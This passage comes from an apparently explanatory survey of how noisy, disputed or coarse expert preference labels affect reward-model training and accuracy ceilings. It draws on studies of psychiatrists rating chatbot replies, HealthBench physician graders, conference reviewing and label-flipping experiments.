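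This reward handles disagreement differently from the Bradley–Terry loss. If 70% of experts prefer B, a judge that always picks B matches a random expert's label 70% of the time, while a judge that picks B 70% of the time matches it only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Training therefore rewards always giving the majority verdict, so a 55–45 split leads to the same confident answer as a 95–5 split. A developer who needs to know which items experts disagree on must get that information another way.

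The judge could also learn by imitating experts' written reasons, but Wang and colleagues got worse results this way. Their judge scored 88.1 on RewardBench after learning to write the annotators' justifications before its verdict, and 90.0 after learning to write only the verdict. They suspect that a model can work out the reasons for a preference better than it can use people's free-form explanations. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by rewarding any reasoning that leads to the right verdict. Tong and colleagues chose it for their Scientific Judge. It isn't always the better choice, since direct fine-tuning on labels beat it at predicting journal tiers.

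### Random errors and one-sided errors

Experts also make mistakes, and the effect depends on whether the mistakes cancel out. Suppose that a share p of experts would prefer B, and that a fraction e of all labels then flip at random. The share of labels that favour B becomes:

½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

With p = 0.7 and e = 0.2, this is 0.62. The score gap that minimises the loss shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but B still scores higher. This holds for any error rate below 50%, so with enough data the model can still learn the right order.

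If a fraction e of the labels are flipped at random, the reward model needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect a small preference equally well, because the flips multiply the signal by 1 − 2e but leave the scatter between labels about the same. That is 2.8 times as many labels at an error rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

One-sided errors do not average out as more labels are collected. Suppose 60% of experts would prefer the shorter of two proposals on its merits, but 30% of those experts mistake length for thoroughness and choose the longer one. If no errors go the other way, only 42% of the labels favour the shorter proposal. The model will learn that the longer one is better, and more labels of the same kind will make it more confident.

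A developer who knows the rate of random flips can correct the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for a related method that trains a language model directly on preference pairs:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(B over A) − e × loss(A over B)] / (1 − 2e)

This removes the average effect of the flips. At an error rate of 50%, the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero. The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to flip. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) drops that assumption and estimates each pair's chance of error from its content. But labels alone can't show whether experts value long proposals or are misled by them, so someone has to recheck a sample to find out.

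Another option is to use a model to find the errors. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed every label that differed from a trained model's prediction, which was 25% of one dataset and 20% of another. Language models trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals. This approach makes sense when most of the reversed labels are mistakes, but it could erase a minority view in a field with real differences of opinion.

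### Experiments with wrong labels

The largest controlled comparison comes from Sun and colleagues, who used six base models and two datasets, with an existing reward model in place of human annotators. They treated that model's scores as the truth and added errors to the labels at six rates from 5% to 38%, with more errors on pairs with similar scores. They trained each new reward model on 40,000 labels and had it pick the best of 500 outputs for each test prompt. The existing model then scored the picks.

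In this simulation, Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Above that, the classifiers' performance fell less. Expert labels probably have an error rate above 10%. If every label had the same independent chance of error, the 61% agreement that Bao and colleagues found between conference reviewers would imply that about 27% were wrong. Classifiers are therefore worth testing on expert data, although real experts disagree for reasons that the simulation leaves out.

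Sun and colleagues also found that comparing outputs written for different prompts produced better reward models, especially when two outputs for the same prompt were similar in quality. With research proposals, however, an expert who compares two on different subjects may choose the more interesting subject rather than the better proposal.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured accuracy directly. Wu took human preferences between chatbot replies, reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels at random, and trained two small models on the results. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% of the labels reversed and fell to chance with 50% reversed.

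The score gaps shrank much sooner. The average gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula above broadly predicts this, since random flips shrink the gaps before they change the order. An accuracy test alone can therefore miss a lot of damage. This matters when a developer picks the best of many outputs, because that choice relies on small differences between high scores. At 50% wrong labels, picking the best of 64 replies was no better than picking at random, yet the faulty model's scores for the chosen replies kept rising as the number of replies to pick from grew.

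Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the models learned almost nothing useful. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm, which is surprising because the Bradley–Terry loss changes a model most when a clear pair has the wrong label. Experts are most likely to err on close pairs, but they would get only about half of them wrong, so reversing all of them is harsher than ordinary expert error.

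Afsharrad and colleagues tested their method on graded labels that had been altered. Moving labels by one level, such as from "better" to "much better", made little difference even when every label moved, because the learned cut-off points shifted too. Replacing 25% of the labels with random ones also did little harm, but a random label often favours the same response as the original, so this is a milder test than reversing 25% of the labels.

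A label can also lose information without being wrong. If 70% of experts would prefer B, one expert's choice records only A or B. Liu, Pan and colleagues measured the effect of this loss by using a large reward model to simulate labels of different precision. They trained two smaller models on these labels and tested them on new data from the same source and on RewardBench.

| Type of label | Llama 1B, same source | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same source | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
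|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Finer labels made almost no difference on familiar data but raised RewardBench scores by four to five points. Most of that gain came from adding a middle option. The gain may be smaller with human experts, because these labels came from a simulated annotator that always reported its preferences without bias.

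In a separate experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues varied the share of tied pairs while keeping the training set at 32,768 pairs. Ties had no consistent effect on accuracy unless every pair was tied, in which case the models learned nothing. But including some ties made the predicted probabilities far more realistic. Without ties, the Gemma model chose correctly in 94% of test pairs from the same source, yet its average loss against the simulated probabilities was 6.5, compared with 0.69 for a model that assigned 50% to every pair. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the Gemma model's loss fell to 0.60. Dropping disputed pairs may therefore do little harm if a model only has to pick the winner in each pair, but it can make the model badly overconfident.

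### How much does more data help?

More preference data helps, but each extra label adds less than the one before. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A much larger reward model supplied the labels and scored the outputs that the trained models picked. The improvement over an average output grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

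On that curve, performance improves slightly more from 3,000 to 30,000 comparisons than from 30,000 to 300,000, although the second step requires ten times as many new labels. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the experiment clearly rules out improvement in proportion to the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple selection problem. If output quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 random outputs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Comparisons help identify the best outputs, but outputs become rarer as their quality rises further above the mean. The pattern also held when 33.6% of the labels were wrong, although the fit was looser. The researchers suspect that noisy labels require more data before the pattern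 becomes clear.

Results vary more in studies with human judgements. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) used PRISM, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot replies. Performance improved with more data and larger models, and the differences between model sizes narrowed as the data grew.

Wang, Lin and colleagues worked on a far larger scale, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. They took pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and labelled the one with more net votes as better. As the training data grew, the models steadily improved at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the point. The larger models also improved on questions with a correct answer. On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no clear improvement at any model size.

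The researchers' explanation is that their models became less sensitive to style as they grew, while some of the subjective tests favour longer or richer answers. If they are right, the tests partly reward a bias that the models had lost. But the result is also a warning that millions of general votes may not teach a model what specialists value, since judging the promise of a research idea is closer to the subjective tests than to answering a question with a known answer.

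The source of the data can matter more than the amount. The same 7-billion-parameter model, trained separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, scored 84.4 on RewardBench with StackExchange data, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora. Wang and colleagues reached 94.1 with fewer than 7,000 carefully filtered training pairs and some further tuning. Their base model already scored 84.0 when only prompted to compare responses, so the human labels just had to refine its judgement.

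Developers can combine cheap general data with a small specialist set. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained models on forum votes and then on one of three human preference datasets, which had 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. These models generally did better than models that skipped the forum votes. The benefit was greatest when human data was limited, and it exceeded 10% on some tests. These studies didn't use specialists' verdicts on research or clinical replies, but most expert datasets are closer in size to the smallest of the three.

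## How often do experts disagree, and why?

More labels help a reward model only if they contain a consistent pattern to learn. Experts often disagree even when they have similar training and use the same rubric, and a developer can respond sensibly only after finding out why.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three certified psychiatrists to judge 360 chatbot replies to people in distress. The researchers wrote the users' messages, which covered problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Four language models each answered 90 messages.

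The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together discussing the rubric and practising on examples. Working alone, each then rated every reply without knowing which model wrote it. This produced 1,080 annotations, each with eight scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Factor | Intraclass correlation, one rater | Intraclass correlation, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean score from A, B and C |
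|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82, 3.54, 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33, 3.96, 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32, 3.94, 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28, 3.78, 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19, 3.65, 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42, 3.76, 3.69 |
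| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20, 3.73, 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94, 3.72, 3.54 |

Every reliability figure for a single rater is below 0.40, which Jafari and colleagues classify as poor. This is partly because most replies scored well on harm. The scores varied so little from reply to reply that even small differences between raters lowered the figures substantially. A typical score was only about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average.

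The psychiatrists' disagreement was high on the most dangerous subjects. Ratings differed from the mean by an average of 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The figure for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602, although Jafari and colleagues say that suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists more than any other category. The six most disputed replies did all concern suicide or self-harm.

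Boundaries, the factor covering how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help, had an alpha of −0.203. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative value as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, others scored it low. But alpha can fall below zero without any such reversal. Suppose one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. They always differ by two points, whereas two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool would be identical half the time. Alpha is then about −1, although neither rater has ranked any reply above another.

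The real scores were close to this example. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A scored 4, and to 89% of the rest. If a developer turned C's boundaries scores into preference pairs, at least 85% of the pairs would be ties. C applied a standard that almost no reply met, but the three psychiatrists did not want opposite things from a reply.

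In interviews after the rating, C reported giving a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot can't know a user's culture, circumstances or access to care. A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, and accepted a reply that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat.

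Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had three coherent clinical outlooks: safety first, engagement, and cultural context. These outlooks explain the boundaries scores well but the harm scores poorly. The researchers describe psychiatrist C as seeing the most potential for harm, because C gave the highest harm scores. On the study's rubric, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C rated the replies as the safest. C was strict about disclaimers and empathy, but not more worried about danger.

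### Would more psychiatrists help?

Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging nor a larger panel can resolve this kind of disagreement. Their own results show that averaging helps a lot. With all eight factors pooled, reliability was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three. A standard formula predicts how far this would continue:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

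Here r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. The formula gives 0.525 for three psychiatrists, matching the study, and predicts that nine would reach 0.75, which the researchers class as excellent. Boundaries would need 32 psychiatrists to reach that level. That is expensive, but possible for a test set.

The formula assumes that additional psychiatrists would differ about as much as these three did, and three people are too few to check that. The evidence for each outlook also comes from only one person. A panel of 30 psychiatrists might divide into three groups, or C might turn out to be unusual.

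The claim is right in a narrower sense. A larger panel would give a stable estimate of psychiatrists' average opinion and of how their opinions are divided, but any two members would still disagree as often as before. A developer also still wouldn't know whether the average is the right target.

The study used only one rubric, so it can't show that experts would still disagree this much with a better one. On the boundaries scale, a reply scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Psychiatrist A could reasonably give it a 4 and C a 2. Asking about the disclaimer and the referral separately would probably remove much of this disagreement, though the psychiatrists might still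 differ over how much a missing disclaimer matters.

### Agreement on other expert panels

Physicians agreed more often in HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. They answered a narrower yes-or-no question about whether a reply met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, and nearly all cases had exactly two graders, so the agreement rate was about 77.5%. Because 77% of verdicts were "yes", chance would produce agreement on about 65% of cases, and kappa is roughly 0.36. OpenAI's paper gives a lower range of 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives the less common "no" verdicts equal weight.

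The disagreement also had different sources. Differences in physicians' general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was random. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

OpenAI's later version, HealthBench Professional, settles disagreements before the test is used. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the test for clinicians, describes three phases. One physician writes the conversation and a rubric for it, other physicians review them, and a final adjudication resolves ambiguities. This reduced 15,079 candidates to 525 tasks. The process should catch mistakes and unclear criteria. However, the later physicians check an existing rubric instead of writing their own, so their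 reviews do not show how often physicians would independently want the same things from a reply.

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a test for reward models that judge answers about medical images, provides less evidence of agreement between doctors than it appears to. Three general practitioners chose the better of two answers on six qualities, including accuracy and relevance, for 1,026 cases. Ding and colleagues checked 84 of the uncertain cases and found that at least two doctors agreed every time, which is inevitable with three people and two options. How often all three agree is more informative, since this would happen only 25% of the time if they chose at random. Ding and colleagues report full consensus on most of the six qualities, but the labels went through several rounds of review to make them consistent, so this may overstate how often the doctors agreed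 at first.

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about 10% of submissions to two independent review committees. In 2014 the committees reached different decisions on 26% of these papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report 23% for 2021 and estimate that about half of the list of accepted papers would change if the process were run again.

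These two figures are compatible because most papers are rejected. If both committees accept 11.5% of papers, both reject 65.5%, and each accepts half of the 23% they disagree on, then each accepts 23% in total and rejects half of the papers the other accepts. Kappa is then about 0.35, almost the same as for the HealthBench physicians. It is higher than the 0.22 implied by Bao and colleagues' figure for individual conference reviewers, as we would expect if combining several opinions cancels some of the error. That comparison is rough, though, because ranking two papers is a different task from deciding whether to accept one.

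### Five causes of disagreement

An agreement rate doesn't reveal its causes. Two experts may split because one misread the reply, or because they have different ideas of good care. The main causes call for different checks and remedies:

| Cause | How to detect it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and guessing | Show the same item to the same expert again | Shorter sessions, and averaging several verdicts |
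| An unclear task | Run a pilot and ask experts how they understood each criterion | Rewriting or splitting criteria, and practising on examples |
| Missing context | Add the missing facts and see whether verdicts converge | Fuller descriptions of the case |
| Different thresholds | Compare experts' rankings as well as their categories | Comparisons between outputs, shared reference examples, or adjusting for strictness |
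| Different values | Look for stable differences that survive the other checks, then interview the experts | A decision about whose standard to use, since more labels will not remove the difference |

#### Slips and guessing

Having experts judge the same items twice helps show whether they disagree only because of random slips. If two experts have the same view and make random slips equally often, they should agree with each other as often as each agrees with their own earlier verdicts. If they agree with each other less often, slips cannot fully explain their disagreement.

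In some fields, slips and changes of mind may explain most of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite studies of pathologists examining breast biopsies. On atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, agreement was 48%. When the same pathologists looked at the same atypia slides again, they agreed with their own first diagnosis only 53% of the time. The two figures come from separate analyses, but they suggest that firm differences between pathologists explain little of the disagreement. Neither the HealthBench physicians nor the three psychiatrists judged any item twice, so the same comparison isn't possible for them.

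In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts in language technology and IT who scored AI-generated business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores. The result shows that experts can change their scores, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

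Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual method of training chatbots on people's preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some people have no stable opinion to report. In the PRISM collection of chatbot ratings, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

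Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds:

- **Non-attitudes** come from people who have no real preference but have to answer. Their ratings change when the item is repeated.
- **Constructed preferences** are formed on the spot and depend on what the person happens to notice. Rewording the item can change them.
- **Measurement artefacts** come from problems such as careless reading or a confusing task.
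- **Genuine preferences** are stable over time and across equivalent wordings.

Of 44 cases in which someone gave identical content scores at least 15 points apart, 57% were classed as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the shares do not show how common each kind is in the whole dataset. In a test of wording, people rated pairs of requests that meant the same thing, and the two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of pairs. One person gave a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

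These raters were members of the public, and experts may be more consistent on questions in their own field. Repeating some items would test this cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their answers. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to spot someone who is guessing but not to measure consistency precisely. With 20 repeats, an estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

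#### An unclear task

Annotators may also disagree because a criterion is ambiguous. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they will disagree even if each is consistent, so showing each annotator the same items twice won't reveal the problem. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends running a small pilot study, then examining every disagreement to see whether clearer instructions would resolve it.

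They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. In one study of violence on television, researchers defined their categories so tightly that annotators agreed well, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. A strict rubric can replace experts' judgement with a rule that is easy to follow but measures the wrong thing.

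#### Missing context

The HealthBench data offer the clearest evidence on missing context. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of cases where the medical evidence was unclear, and 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out information or was ambiguous. Physicians can apparently agree that a question has no settled answer and on how a chatbot should handle it, but they have more trouble agreeing when they have to guess at the patient's situation.

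The psychiatrists described the same problem. B pointed out that a reply could help one patient and harm another, and that each rater might imagine a different patient. Expert panels could therefore agree more if they were told the patient's age, history and access to care, although a chatbot may not have those facts when it replies.

In the HealthBench comparison, conversations with missing information may also be graded on criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the reply asked for enough context. A firmer test would have physicians judge the same reply with and without the missing facts. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of that variation has other causes.

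#### Different thresholds

Two experts can rank outputs identically and still label them differently. Suppose they put ten replies in the same order, but one calls the best eight acceptable and the other only the best three. They would agree on the labels of five replies, giving a kappa of 0.19. If they compared the replies two at a time, they would agree on all 45 pairs.

Comparisons avoid the problem of different thresholds, but a reward model trained on these experts' comparisons could learn to rank replies perfectly without learning which ones are safe enough to send.

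Experts may be strict about some things and lenient about others, as C was. HealthBench shows signs of this too. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to have a different standard for each criterion, these individual standards accounted for about half of the variation previously attributed to the criteria. Adjusting for each expert's overall average would miss such differences, so developers should check strictness separately for each criterion.

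#### Different values

The remaining differences may be matters of principle. For example, C thinks a chatbot must always identify itself, and no additional fact about the patient would show that A was wrong to disagree.

Interviews can uncover such principles, but people do not always describe their own judgements accurately. Lin and colleagues asked their nine experts to write down their criteria, then used them to adjust a language model to imitate each expert. Adding the criteria to information about the expert's professional background made the model's scores less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some may have been explaining their decisions in hindsight. The method, which the researchers tested on only one fairly small model, could also be at fault.

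A stronger test is to ask experts for their principles first and see whether these predict their verdicts on new items. Jafari and colleagues similarly recommend that experts state their clinical outlook before rating. If experts who share an outlook also give similar ratings, the outlook is probably real. Otherwise, what the interviews recorded as philosophies may only be individual habits.

### Should developers average disagreement away or keep it?

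Averaging is most justified when experts are trying to estimate the same thing and make independent mistakes. The gain from using three psychiatrists instead of one shows that they shared a view that was partly obscured in their individual ratings. A developer may also need a single decision, because a chatbot has to send one reply. And treating every stray answer as a viewpoint would mean treating a random rating of "Hello" like a considered opinion.

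Ghafouri and colleagues go further and suggest excluding unreliable responses or giving them less weight. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The data came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 members of the public rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were.

The reported 18.6% is hard to reconcile with the details. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported figure is close to the sum of the two, 28 of 150. A developer would apply only one of these filters, so about 11% is a better estimate of the effect of removing inconsistent annotators.

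The filter is also questionable. It counted people as inconsistent if their ratings varied widely within a theme, relative to how much they varied overall, and did not use repeated items. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests that ranged from harmless to dangerous, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones within a theme could look less consistent than someone who condemns the whole theme. The more "consistent" annotators did rate requests as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Filtering this way could replace a mixed panel with a stricter one, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether it would produce better reward models.

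Li and colleagues interpret the same ratings as evidence of real differences between people. They found that annotators with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, and that more educated annotators tended to give lower ones. Random slips would not produce such patterns. But annotators' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Differences between the requests explained much of the rest.

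The case for keeping disagreement is strongest when the average matches nobody's opinion. The psychiatrists' mean score for boundaries was about 3.2, and a 3 on the rubric means that a reply has a partial disclaimer but is still somewhat too directive. Psychiatrist A thought most replies were better than that, and Psychiatrist C thought nearly all were worse. A reward model trained on the average would learn a standard that neither of them held.

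Jafari and colleagues also suggest sending replies that are likely to divide experts to a person for review. This requires predicting which replies those are, and Borgohain and Mariathas had little success. They measured how often a disputed case received a higher predicted risk of disagreement than an undisputed one, where 50% is chance. Predictions based on simple features such as length and wording scored 58%, and those based on numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance. They cite a study of eye scans that reached 78%, so the approach may work better for standardised images than for open-ended replies.

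Kraus and Kroll sensibly suggest choosing between the two positions according to the task. If experts are counting something visible, a disagreement is an error to fix, but if they have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, some disagreement is information about the people whose judgement the model should represent. Most expert judgements involve both kinds of disagreement. For example, a clinical reply can include a wrong dose, which experts should correct, and have a tone that they may reasonably judge differently.

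Developers should store each expert's verdict with an anonymous identifier, and repeat some items, even if they plan to train on averages. They can compute an average or majority label later, but they cannot recover the individual verdicts from that label.

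## What is the highest accuracy that disagreement allows?

A reward model can match an expert's labels more often than another expert does, because any one expert sometimes makes a mistake or holds a minority view, while a model can give the majority's answer every time. If two experts agree on 65% of preference pairs, the accuracy ceiling could be as high as 77%.

### From agreement to a ceiling

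Suppose a share p of experts prefers Proposal B to Proposal A, and let d be the distance between p and one half. If 70% of experts prefer B, d is 0.2. Two randomly chosen experts agree if both prefer B or both prefer A, which has a probability of:

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2d²

When experts split 70–30, two experts chosen at random agree 58% of the time. The best possible model always picks the majority's choice, so it matches a random expert with probability ½ + d, or 70%, where d is the majority's share minus ½. The generative judges described earlier learn to pick the majority's choice.

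Over a whole test set, we average both quantities:

agreement rate = ½ + 2 × (average of d²)

ceiling = ½ + (average of d)

The agreement rate doesn't determine the ceiling exactly, but it limits it on both sides. Since d is at most ½, 2d² is never more than d, so the ceiling is at least as high as the agreement rate. The average of a set of numbers is also never more than the square root of the average of their squares, which gives the upper limit:

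agreement rate ≤ ceiling ≤ ½ + ½√(2 × agreement rate − 1)

If the labels are balanced, kappa equals 2 × agreement rate − 1, so the highest achievable accuracy lies between (1 + kappa)/2 and (1 + √kappa)/2.

| Agreement rate | Kappa | Lowest ceiling, and the pairs that produce it | Highest ceiling, and the pairs that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | 65%: experts are unanimous on 30% of pairs and evenly split on 70% | 77%: every pair splits experts 77–23 |
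| 73% | 0.46 | 73%: unanimous on 46%, evenly split on 54% | 84%: every pair splits experts 84–16 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 80%: unanimous on 60%, evenly split on 40% | 89%: every pair splits experts 89–11 |

When experts are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, a model has no advantage over another expert, because both match the label on every unanimous pair and half the time on the others. If every pair instead splits experts 77–23, a model can do better than another expert by learning the majority view, which each expert departs from 23% of the time.

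Real datasets fall between these extremes. For example, if the splits are spread evenly from 50–50 to 100–0, the agreement rate is 67% and the ceiling is 75%.

The limits based on the agreement rate also hold for unbalanced yes-or-no labels, but they are less informative. The HealthBench physicians agreed on about 77.5% of cases, so the highest possible accuracy is between 77.5% and 87%. Since 77% of their verdicts were "yes", a model that always answered "yes" would be 77% accurate, just below that range.

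### One expert's label or a majority label?

The ceiling also depends on what the test counts as the right answer. Suppose 84% of experts favour the better option on every pair. A perfect model always picks that option, so it scores 84% against single labels. If the test uses the majority label from three experts, the label is the better option with probability:

0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16 = 0.93

The same model now scores 93%, and it would score 97% against the majority of five. The score rises because the labels are more predictable, while the model itself is unchanged. A majority vote doesn't help when experts are evenly split on a pair, because the panel's verdict is then as unpredictable as one person's.

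Adding more pairs doesn't raise the ceiling. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested models on 16,038 pairs of chatbot replies, using votes from 6,120 people and leaving out ties. They argue that such a large set reduces the noise from individual labels, and it does reduce the margin of error to less than one percentage point. But the ceiling stays the same because each pair has only one vote.

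Random mistakes in the test labels lower scores in a similar way. Suppose a model picks the better option 90% of the time, but 20% of the test labels are flipped at random. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

It therefore scores only 74%. A developer who knows the error rate e can reverse the calculation:

true accuracy = (score − e) / (1 − 2e)

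*TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, uses a version of this correction for three possible labels. Its annotators agreed with each other 71.7% of the time, which implies that each was right 83.9% of the time if all their disagreements were random errors. The model matched the annotators on 60.3% of items, and the correction raises this to 68.9%.

The correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but people and models often find the same items difficult. Suppose half the pairs are easy, and the model and the annotators make no errors on them. On the other half, the model is right 80% of the time and 40% of the labels are wrong. The model's true accuracy is still 90% and the overall label error rate is still 20%, but the model scores 78% against the labels, and the formula would raise that to 97%.

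The choice of label matters for other measures too. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (Foley, 2018) simulated annotators who judged whether web pages were controversial, and measured the probability that they ranked a controversial page above an uncontroversial one, where 0.5 is chance. A simulated annotator typically scored 0.852 against another person's label, 0.874 against a label that counted a page as controversial if anyone thought so, and 0.890 against the average label.

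The simulation estimates how well one person predicts the labels, and a model that has learned the annotators' shared view can do better than that. Foley therefore overstated the result by concluding that the best published model, with an accuracy of 0.856, had reached the highest accuracy possible on the dataset.

### Where in the range is the ceiling?

Labels from two or three experts per pair can't show whether the ceiling is near the top or the bottom of its range. If each expert picks the first of two options with probability p, two experts agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), and three all agree with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p). Both depend only on p(1 − p), so the third expert's label reveals nothing new about the mix of pairs.

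A fourth expert helps only a little. At 65% agreement, four experts would all agree on 39% of pairs if the ceiling were at its lowest and 36% if it were at its highest. Detecting that difference would take more than a thousand pairs. With ten experts per pair, the figures are 30% and 8%, which even a small sample can distinguish. Having many experts judge a few pairs is therefore worthwhile, even if most of the dataset has only one label per pair.

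With enough experts, a developer can estimate the highest possible accuracy directly by averaging, across items, the share of experts on the majority side. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) equivalently estimates the lowest possible error rate by averaging the share on the minority side. This estimate is correct on average if the shares are exact, but a small panel gives only rough shares, and chance partly determines which side has the majority.

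In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, five designers judged each pair, and on average 74.1% of them agreed with the majority. *TASTE* describes this figure as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but the formula counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority. Five people tossing coins would score 68.75% on the same formula, though nobody can predict a coin toss more than half the time. Allowing for this, 74.1% implies that the highest possible accuracy against a single designer's label is between 59% and 69%.

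Models in *TASTE* have the easier task of predicting the majority label of all five designers. If every pair were equally disputed, the ceiling for that task would be above 82%. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% as a probable sign of leaked test data or faulty labels. An accuracy that high is a sensible reason to check the result, but it doesn't prove that something went wrong.

One solution is to estimate the ceiling from one group of annotators' labels and test the model against another group's. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) does this by randomly dividing each item's annotators into two groups. If a model scores clearly above the ceiling, the paper's fixed rule is to suspect a ceiling estimate that is too low, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures, and never to conclude that the model is superhuman.

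Another approach, which needs fewer annotators, is to ask each one how likely others are to agree and use the answers as soft labels. But *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) warns that poor estimates can make the lowest possible error look far too high. If 90% of experts would choose B but annotators cautiously estimate 70%, the highest possible accuracy will appear to be 70%, and a good model could exceed it.

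### Assumptions and sampling error

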